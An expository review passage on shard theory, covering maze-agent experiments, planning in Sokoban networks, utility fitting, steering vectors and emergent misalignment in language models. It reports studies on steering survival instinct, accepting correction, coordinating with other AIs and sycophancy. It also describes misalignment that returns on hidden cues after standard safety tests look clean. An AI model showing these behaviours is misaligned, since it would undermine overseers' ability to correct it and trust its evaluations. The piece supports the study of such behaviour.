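They discussed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The reader gave it even odds of finding the cheese in more than 90% of the test mazes, and a 20% chance of finding it in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. The reader also suggested comparing the mazes in which both agents failed, to see whether they took the same path to the same place.

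Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The cheese was always near the corner in the training mazes, and the experiment would show whether a different learner resolves that ambiguity differently. A high score would not show that skill removes competing influences, because the original mouse was already very good at its training task.

The other experiment was to change the training mazes. The reader predicted that even a slight change might produce a "pure cheese-finder", and suggested sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, or scattering its 25 possible positions across the maze. Turner doubted that most slight changes would do this, but agreed that scattering the positions could well produce something closer to a cheese-shard that is active everywhere. The reader asked where an agent trained on two corners would go when it missed the cheese. Turner guessed that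 it would end up far to the right and either high or low. He did not know whether it would have one influence towards the right or one towards each corner, so shard theory gave him no firm prediction about this.

### What changing the training mazes did

One reader predicted that the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares would find it more than 95% of the time. Turner, who had just posted the results of Langosco and colleagues, replied "Nice prediction!", though he had found a few videos in which this agent missed the cheese. The corner influence nearly disappears from behaviour when training rewards cheese-seeking almost everywhere, as it does here because a region that size covers the whole of many mazes.

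The reader also wondered how subtracting the cheese vector would affect a network that always finds the cheese. The 15 by 15 network comes close to that, and Turner found that the subtraction suppressed cheese-seeking in this network and others.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested small changes more closely. They built a maze game in which the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, and varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents kept favouring the corner until that share reached about 10%. When an adversary chose the training mazes, a share of 1% was enough to stop them favouring it.

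These results support the reader about large changes and Turner about slight ones. An even split between two corners would put the cheese in the bottom right in half the training mazes, which would raise the share of informative mazes far above 10%. But changing one maze in a hundred left ordinary training with much the same problem. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, substantially longer training made the agents only slightly more likely to pursue the cheese when it was apart from the dish. If the second attraction were just an error that practice removes, longer training should have had a larger effect.

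Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual trained agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze. As the share of informative mazes rose, or the adversary improved, the agents succeeded at more of the positions. An agent partway along this progression therefore pursues the cheese in some positions and neglects it in others. A shard theorist would describe this as an influence that spreads to more contexts as reward reinforces it there. One could also describe it as a single goal emerging from errors.

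For the same reason, an agent that always found the cheese would not refute shard theory, which predicts that an influence rewarded everywhere will be active everywhere. A better experiment would make agents more skilled without training them on any more mazes that separate the cheese from the corner. If the corner influence still faded, that would support the single-goal view.

### Whether one ranking can describe the mouse

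Turner also rejected the assumption that a capable agent must have a single objective. In his view, an agent with shards could choose actions by modelling their consequences without searching for the best outcome under an objective that stays fixed across situations. He offered to bet that an account based on shards would predict the behaviour of even GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, better than one based on goals, but he did not propose a measurement to settle the bet.

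For the mouse, Grietzer and Turner relied partly on the effect of straight-line distance, which a simple discounted ranking cannot explain. They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. Their regressions used only one decision square from each maze, so they could not test this, but the network's action probabilities on the other squares could be used to do so.

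Suppose the mouse prefers the corner to the cheese when it is at the decision square, and a tester then moves the mouse ten steps towards the cheese. The cheese is now ten steps closer and the corner ten steps farther away. At the discount rate used in training, 0.1% per step, the value of the cheese relative to the corner rises by about 2% (1 / 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.02). If the mouse now strongly prefers the cheese, a ranking with that discount rate explains the switch only if the two options were almost tied before.

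A defender of the single ranking could choose a higher discount rate. At 10% per step, the same move makes the cheese about eight times as valuable relative to the corner. The tester should therefore estimate the rate in one set of mazes and use it to predict where the mouse will switch in another set.

Grietzer and Turner accepted that some simple but clever utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers, might predict the mouse's behaviour well. They thought no reasonable utility function would predict it perfectly, and that the main issue was which description approximated it best. A function that assigns a separate value to cheese at every combination of distances could fit almost any behaviour, but it would no longer be a simple alternative to contextual influences.

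Different parts of one network can also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found that, in CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value a location. This counts against a single objective shared by the whole network, but a single ranking of outcomes could still explain the agent's moves, because only the actor chooses them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised a different doubt about capable agents. He accepted that an AI might have shards, but argued that what they became once the AI began to reflect would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts between them. For example, people often care more about someone in front of them than someone far away, and a person who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide that being nearby should count for less.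 Soares's argument limits what we can learn from the mouse, which cannot reflect, though it does not show that reflection leads to a single ranking.

### Agents that plan

The reader also asked whether a stronger network could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Turner thought a network basically couldn't do this without a substantial change in architecture, because deep convolutional networks represent search awkwardly. Studies of Sokoban agents have since shown that networks can learn to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning. Sokoban rewards planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The main network in these studies is convolutional, but it also has memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

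Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either output could also be "never". When drawn as arrows, the outputs often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, these routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

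The intervention with probe directions described earlier changed the agent's own route. It also changed the routes along which the agent pushed boxes, though less reliably. The agent pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They found strong evidence of plans but no representation of each plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

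A 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains how the same kind of network could choose a route without such a comparison. They found that the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. When they removed the connections between the two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

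This competition resembles the "bidding" in Pope and Turner's account, but both routes take a box to a target. An agent that plans its route must still choose a destination. It could rank every destination on one fixed scale, or it could choose whichever one the context makes most attractive. In Sokoban, the reward favours putting boxes on targets in every level, so the two kinds of planner would behave alike. To tell them apart, a researcher could train an agent with two kinds of target, reward each kind in different surroundings, and then offer both kinds together in new surroundings.

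The Sokoban agent also shows that an objective fitted to behaviour can be misleading. The agent usually takes short routes, as it would if it were minimising the penalty of 0.1 per step in its training reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing its routes do not encode their length. It usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ harmlessly from its training reward.

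Turner's doubt about convolutional networks now looks too strong. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, which is closer in design to the mouse's network.

### Fitting one ranking to a language model

Language models are much more capable than maze agents, and testers can ask them to choose between almost any two outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such choices to look for a single ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B".

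The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, the probability falls to 69%. A fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices. If one set of these values predicts the choices well, the model's choices come close to following a single ranking.

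Larger models gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

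Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow and increasingly guide the models' decisions. The critic of the maze statistics had predicted roughly this trend.

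But the method removes some effects of context before it fits the ranking. Because wording and order can affect answers, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the results. Suppose a model always chooses x when x is listed first, but only 40% of the time when x is listed second. The pooled figure is 70%, which looks like a moderate preference for x, although reversing the order usually changes the model's choice. Pooling is a sensible way to measure an average preference, but it cannot show whether the preference is the same in every context.

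### Where the single ranking fails

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests how changing the list of options affects a model's choices. When a model has to answer with a single symbol, the odds of option A over option B depend only on the difference between their scores. If those scores are fixed, adding a third option should not change the odds, whatever its own score. In the tests, adding an option that was plainly worse than another on the list often changed them, so the scores for A and B must have depended on what else was available.

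The method can detect a stable utility function when a model has one. The researchers trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then accurately estimated that level from lists the model had not seen in training. Ordinary models' choices were coherent about economic content but still changed with features that should be irrelevant.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' numerical answers were consistent with each other. For example, a model that estimates someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen should also estimate that the person would pay $6 to swap the pen for the mug. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. However, the answers were about what a person would want, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences.

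Failures like these count against a fixed ranking but do not directly support shard theory. The theory predicts that preferences will vary with similarity to past reward, but a model that favours whichever option comes first may just be sensitive to the question's format.

Changing the setting is more informative. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including policies and lives saved in different countries. A single ranking for each model and kind of outcome predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

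They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The promised outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged the work without being told which version had produced it.

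| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The ranking that predicted the models' choices had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. The other comparisons show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The last comparison also shows that the stated consequence of winning could affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so an influence built by that training may have carried over to the writing tasks while the models' other preferences did not. That would fit shard theory, but a general habit of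 responding badly to harmful text would also explain the result.

The experiment does not rule out a single ranking. A model could have one and still ignore a sponsor it believes is fictional, or never adjust its effort according to what it stands to gain. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences measured in one setting therefore seem to carry over to only some others.

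### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) looked for context dependence in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The study took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. Claude models then labelled the values that appeared to guide each response, producing 3,307 different labels. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

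To find out whether a value was tied to a type of task, the researchers compared how often the two occurred together, O, with how often they would if they were unrelated, E:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

p and q are the shares of all conversations in which the value and the task appear. Suppose a value appears in 200 of 10,000 conversations and a task in 500. By chance, they should appear together in about 10. If they appear together in 40, r is 30 / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 9.8, which is far too large to be due to chance.

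Some values, such as transparency, appeared across many contexts, while others were much more specialised. "Historical accuracy" was strongly associated with questions about controversial events, with an r of 24.6, and "healthy boundaries" with relationship advice. Claude's values also varied with those that users expressed. When users expressed values such as authenticity, Claude often expressed them too, but it tended to respond to signs of deception with honesty and ethical integrity.

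We would expect this pattern from influences that depend on context, but also from an adviser with fixed values. Someone who always cares about both historical accuracy and healthy boundaries will rarely mention boundaries when explaining a war. The study counts which values come up, and these can differ between conversations even under a fixed ranking. To challenge the ranking, a tester would have to find two values that conflict in several contexts and show that Claude favours one in some of those contexts and the other in the rest.

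### A test that separates the views

A fairer contest would give both views the same choices and ask which predicts new ones better. The tester would offer an agent the same pairs of outcomes in many contexts, fit two models to its choices in some of those contexts, and test both models in the rest. The fixed-ranking model gives each outcome x one utility u(x):

log-odds of choosing x over y = u(x) − u(y)

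The contextual model adds a term for each feature of the context. With one feature c, it is

log-odds of choosing x over y = u(x) − u(y) + c × (w(x) − w(y))

where w(x) is how much the feature adds to the attraction of x. If every w is the same, the context makes no difference and the two models are identical.

Suppose an agent chooses cheese over the corner 90% of the time in contexts like those where it was rewarded for seeking cheese, and 30% of the time in unfamiliar contexts. If both types of context are equally common, a fixed ranking predicts cheese everywhere and is right 60% of the time. A contextual model that has learned the pattern predicts cheese in familiar contexts and the corner in unfamiliar ones, and is right 80% of the time. If the pattern doesn't hold in contexts left out of the fit, accounting for context won't improve the predictions there and may make them worse.

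Before seeing the results, supporters of a single ranking must say what counts as an outcome. Otherwise they could rescue any ranking by treating "cheese near the corner" and "cheese far from the corner" as different outcomes. They should also be allowed to include delay, effort and the chance of success, because an agent with fixed values would take these into account. Supporters of shard theory must choose context features from the training history, also before seeing the results. As a control, the tester could fit a third model with the same number of features unrelated to past reward, such as the order of the options. If those features improved the predictions just as much, the agent would be sensitive to context but not in the way shard theory predicts.

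The maze regressions come close to this test, but they predicted choices in new random mazes of the same kind and were compared with a constant guess. A stricter version would hold out a whole class of mazes, such as those with cheese in the bottom right, and compare the contextual model with a planner that discounts for delay. For language models, Zhou and Ackerman changed the setting, but they measured effort instead of offering the same choice again. A tester could reuse their outcomes and have models choose between them in a survey, while advising a user, and while carrying out a task. The tester could then predict the choices in one setting from those in the other two.

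## Applying the tests to language models

After the cheese vector worked, the maze team proposed that the same arithmetic could change more important traits in much larger networks. Their algebraic value-editing conjecture holds that people can deeply change many alignment-relevant properties of a model without retraining it. For example, a researcher could record a language model's activations on prompts that lead to nice replies and on prompts that lead to unkind ones. Subtracting the second set from the first would give a "niceness vector", which the researcher could add to the model's activations whenever it runs.

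Turner illustrated the idea with a person watching television. He imagined that if someone could record the person's brain activity with and without the smell of a donut, then add the difference while the person was at work, the person would want to eat more donuts. The dispute over channel 55 applies here too, because the person might simply smell a donut that isn't there.

Turner initially gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly remove or change influences like a "tendency to be nice" in language models. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, then raised it to 65% on 9 March after seeing more results and learning about related work. He also asked readers to predict whether the edits would work better in larger models, could be combined, or would damage general ability.

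Later research is relevant here, but most of the researchers wanted to control models or explain particular failures, not test shard theory. A direction that steers behaviour does not by itself show that the model has a learned motive. To be good evidence of a shard, the direction should normally be active only in certain contexts, those contexts should trace back to training, and removing the direction should leave other influences intact.

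### The first language-model vectors

A language model takes text as input, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It is therefore a policy network whose actions are tokens. At each layer it has a set of activations for every token. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which is where researchers usually add steering vectors.

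In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a blank prompt from its activations for "weddings", then added the resulting vector to the activations at the start of other prompts. At the best layer, more than 90% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. Another vector, "Love" minus "Hate", changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Each published example was the most striking of three attempts.

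The wedding vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to 29,774 general-knowledge prompts. Turner and colleagues speculated that their method changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". But the vector may only make the model represent the text as being about weddings. A model trained to continue text will then write about weddings without having any goal about them.

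Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, chose traits closer to the concerns of alignment. They paired each multiple-choice question with two answers, one that showed a behaviour and one that showed its opposite. They recorded the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences over n questions:

v = (1/n) × Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

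They then added or subtracted v at every token after the user's question. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour, and GPT-4's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter model's written answers. Higher numbers mean more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: subtract / no edit / add | Written answers: subtract / no edit / add |
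|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
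| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Adding the vector had a larger effect than subtracting it for five of the seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test. In the main maze network, by contrast, subtracting the cheese vector had the larger effect, and adding it did almost nothing. The language-model vectors therefore do more than block information the model would otherwise use. However, the refusal vector changed multiple-choice answers but had almost no effect on written ones, and adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy in the multiple-choice test.

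Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did not significantly affect general knowledge. In their tests, the 13-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and gave the correct one a probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the vector for making up facts, which lowered the score to 0.57, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Most of the other changes were smaller.

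### Extracting a persona vector

Chen and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), where they studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make up facts). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which corresponds to the first five steps below. The sixth step is needed to measure selectivity.

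1. Choose a trait and write a description of it, with a rubric for scoring it.
2. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
3. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. A second model scores the answers, and the tester discards any that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds of instruction, and subtract one average from the other.
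5. Add or subtract the resulting vector while the model answers new questions without those instructions, and score the trait again.
6. Score the same answers for other traits, and test the model's general ability with the vector in place.

The size of the edit needs care, as it did in the maze. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector v to the usual length μ of the activations h at that layer:

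h′ = h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

If c is 0.1, the edit is a tenth as long as a typical activation vector. Measuring edits relative to typical activations helps testers compare them between models and notice unusually large ones. But even a short edit can produce a combination of activations that the model never normally has.

The instructions in step 2 ask the model to play a part, so the vector may represent playing that part rather than a disposition the model has without being asked. An evil vector extracted this way shows that the model can depict evil and that a simple edit can make it do so, but it doesn't show whether the model tends towards evil in ordinary use.

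### When the direction is active

Activation along a persona vector varies with context. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection of the activations h at the last token of a prompt onto a persona vector v, (h · v) / ‖v‖, predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer. The tester can calculate this projection before the model starts its answer.

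How closely a model's activations align with a direction can change within an answer. Panickssery and colleagues asked a model whether it would prefer a small cake now or a larger one later. Its activations pointed away from the direction for immediate reward where it chose the later cake, and towards that direction where it mentioned having "just a small one now". The model was not choosing the small cake at that point, so the alignment seems to reflect the idea of immediate reward as well as a preference for it.

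*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar for a "toxic persona" feature found in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. Of the features tested, this one steered the original model most effectively towards misaligned answers. In the pretraining data, the text a model first learns to predict, the feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The paper concludes that the feature represents a simulated character rather than a single trait. A feature that is active on a villain's lines may help the model recognise villains, write their dialogue or both.

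A shard that normally depends on context might still affect behaviour everywhere if its trigger could be switched on by hand. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that persona vectors change behaviour in almost all contexts, and that they open up wide repertoires of behaviour already stored in a model's parameters. But a researcher who adds a vector at every token supplies the activity that context would normally have to produce, so these broad effects may be compatible with context-dependent shards, even though they appear to count against them.

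Removing a direction is a better test of context dependence than adding one. A tester could remove a sycophancy vector in many kinds of conversation, with the formula that Hilton and colleagues used to blind their CoinRun agent. If sycophancy depends on context as shard theory suggests, the edit should change the model's answers where its activations had a large projection onto the vector and leave them almost unchanged elsewhere.

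### Where the directions come from

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved throughout pretraining. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 of these versions. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method cannot work until the model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

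Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although their direction had changed a good deal by then. The similarity between the earliest and final vectors was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is far more than chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

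These vectors therefore come from training, but not from rewards for the traits themselves. During pretraining, the model learned to predict text, including text by and about cruel people, and was not rewarded for harming its users. A shard theorist could say that successful prediction strengthened the computations for writing cruel dialogue in contexts that called for it. That fits Pope and Turner's account of learning, but anyone who thinks language models learn to imitate their training text would expect the same.

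Later training changed how strongly the vectors worked. Developers first trained OLMo on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect only at the second stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as support for the view that pretraining creates many possible characters and later training brings out one of them.

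A rival to shard theory holds that a language model adopts one character at a time. If so, the character's traits should tend to change together. If the model instead has several contextual influences, as shard theory claims, it could be kind in one type of conversation and harmful in another. Researchers can test the two views by training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and seeing where else it behaves badly.

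### Narrow training that changes many traits

Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared the activations of models that had become misaligned through different datasets. They extracted a misalignment direction from each model and found that the similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Edits along such a direction could strengthen or weaken the misalignment. These results suggested that one internal change was behind many kinds of bad behaviour.

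Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends much more on the training data. They used six models and four datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the harmful training, they recorded each model's activations on these prompts and measured how far they lay from the average for the training prompts:

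distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After the training, another language model rated how harmful the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

The influence is strongest in contexts like those that formed it, which resembles shard theory's central prediction more closely than any other result in this line of work. The measure of similarity comes from the network's own activations, which fits the theory's definition of context as the inputs a computation receives. In the maze, by contrast, testers had to guess which kinds of distance would affect the mouse's behaviour.

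The true relationship is probably weaker than −0.73, because the researchers averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. Their main figure also uses the best layer for each model, though the pattern held across many layers. Prompts that leave more freedom in how to answer tended to lie closer to three of the datasets, which may confound the result. They did not lie closer to insecure code, where the pattern still appeared.

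Li and colleagues do not mention shards. They describe the result as ordinary generalisation from training data, and most theories of learning would predict that the effects of training fade with distance from that data. The training also involved copying example answers rather than acting for reward. The experiment therefore supports context dependence but gives little reason to prefer shard theory's explanation of it.

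This does count against the idea that the model simply switches to an evil character. For comparison, the researchers told the original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers first. Across four models and a broader set of prompts, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 after training on insecure code, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. But the correlation with the instruction varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, and the negative correlation was about as strong as that model's correlation after training.

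The internal directions also differed more than Soligo and colleagues had found. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice initially gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is only one comparison in one model, but it is a reason not to assume that "the misalignment direction" is the same after every kind of training.

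Models trained on harmful content written as code were on average 52.5% less misaligned than models trained on the same content written as advice. This fits the findings on distance, because the test questions resembled requests for advice.

### Influences that seem to disappear

A tester who suppresses misalignment also has to check that it is gone in every relevant context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on good answers afterwards, and adding instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Each could make a model look safe in standard tests, but broad misalignment returned when the prompt contained certain cues, which could be hard to predict.

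For shard theory, this is a useful example of an influence that survives when the context no longer triggers it. It also shows that an influence can be strong in a few contexts even when its average effect is low. The equivalent mistake in the maze would be to test only mazes with distant cheese and conclude that the mouse had stopped caring about cheese.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on whether a stable influence exists. A small number of good examples initially seemed enough to erase the misalignment, and changes inside the models did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The paper suggests that the effect may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that seems to recover quickly could still misbehave when the right cue appears. Repeating the paper's experiments with such cues would show whether the recovery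 was real.

Another experiment bears on whether honesty and misalignment are separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to steer the model with an honesty vector taken from the original version. These raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%, but left 24.2% and 20.8% of answers misaligned. If a single factor controlled both traits, restoring honesty should have removed the misalignment as well.

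### More than one refusal direction

Finding one direction that affects a behaviour does not mean that a tester has found the whole mechanism, as research on refusal shows. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported evidence that a single direction determined whether a chat model refused a harmful request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found several such directions, as well as whole cones of directions that affect refusal. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions, with no negative weights.

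Wollschläger and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Suppose x and y are activations along two perpendicular directions, and a later layer computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which equals x + y − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are both 1, the result is 1. If a tester sets x to 0, the result is 0, so y no longer has any effect, though it is still 1. The researchers therefore use a stricter test, in which editing one direction must leave the other unaffected as the model processes the text. Several refusal directions passed.

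Refusal depends on context, since researchers extract these directions from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It also plausibly comes from training, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but neither study tried to trace a direction to particular training examples. The several mechanisms might be subshards that respond to different kinds of request, or redundant copies like the maze network's cheese-tracking channels. A tester would have to compare when each is active to find out. Edits to refusal were not perfectly selective, because they also changed how truthfully models answered other questions. The size of this change depended on how the researchers had found the direction.

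### What else changes when one trait changes

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured selectivity more systematically. They chose 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and admitting uncertainty, and tried to steer each in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 47 and 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The researchers then scored every steered answer for all 67 behaviours.

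They used six sets of prompts, including coding problems, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they tried five steering strengths and generated four answers at each. They fitted a straight line to the scores and averaged its slope over all the prompts. This gave a number M for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. The total side effect is

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × Mᵢⱼ

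where w is the width of the range of strengths that left the text coherent. If w is 4 and each unit of strength raises the score for another behaviour by 0.1, the side effect is 0.4 on their scale from 1 to 4.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Some behaviours were much easier to steer in isolation than others. In the smallest model, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

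The side effects were often lopsided. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A tester therefore has to steer each trait in turn, as in a double dissociation. Comparing the directions of the two steering vectors cannot reveal this asymmetry, because their similarity is the same in either order. The best measure of similarity also explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

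A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. At one end, models took more initiative and explained more, and at the other they became terse. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the models were not simply writing more. The 67 behaviours had only about five effective dimensions of side effects between them, so the number of named traits is a poor guide to the number of separate influences. Still, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the main pattern.

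Before steering the model, Ong and colleagues could often predict whether a side effect would strengthen or weaken another behaviour. They estimated how an edit would change later activations, then used probes to read the affected behaviours from those activations. Among the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Such predictions could help testers choose which other influences to check. But the main analysis pools all six sets of prompts, so it does not show whether side effects depend on context. Analysing the sets separately would test shard theory more directly.

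### The cost of stronger steering

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompts and further training. They tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on 15 measures. To compare the adjustable methods fairly, they increased each one's strength and plotted its side effects against its intended effect.

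Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No steering method produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The table shows three methods in the smaller model. Scores range from 0 to 2. In each pair, the first figure is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Gain in intended concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
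|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Learned direction with adjustable strength at each token | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The second method most resembles the cheese vector. It had a small effect and did a lot of damage. In the other languages, the damage more than doubled while the intended effect stayed the same, so testing a vector only in familiar contexts can make it look more selective than it is. The third method did better because training optimised the direction, but although its effect was stronger, it still reduced relevance more than the prompt did.

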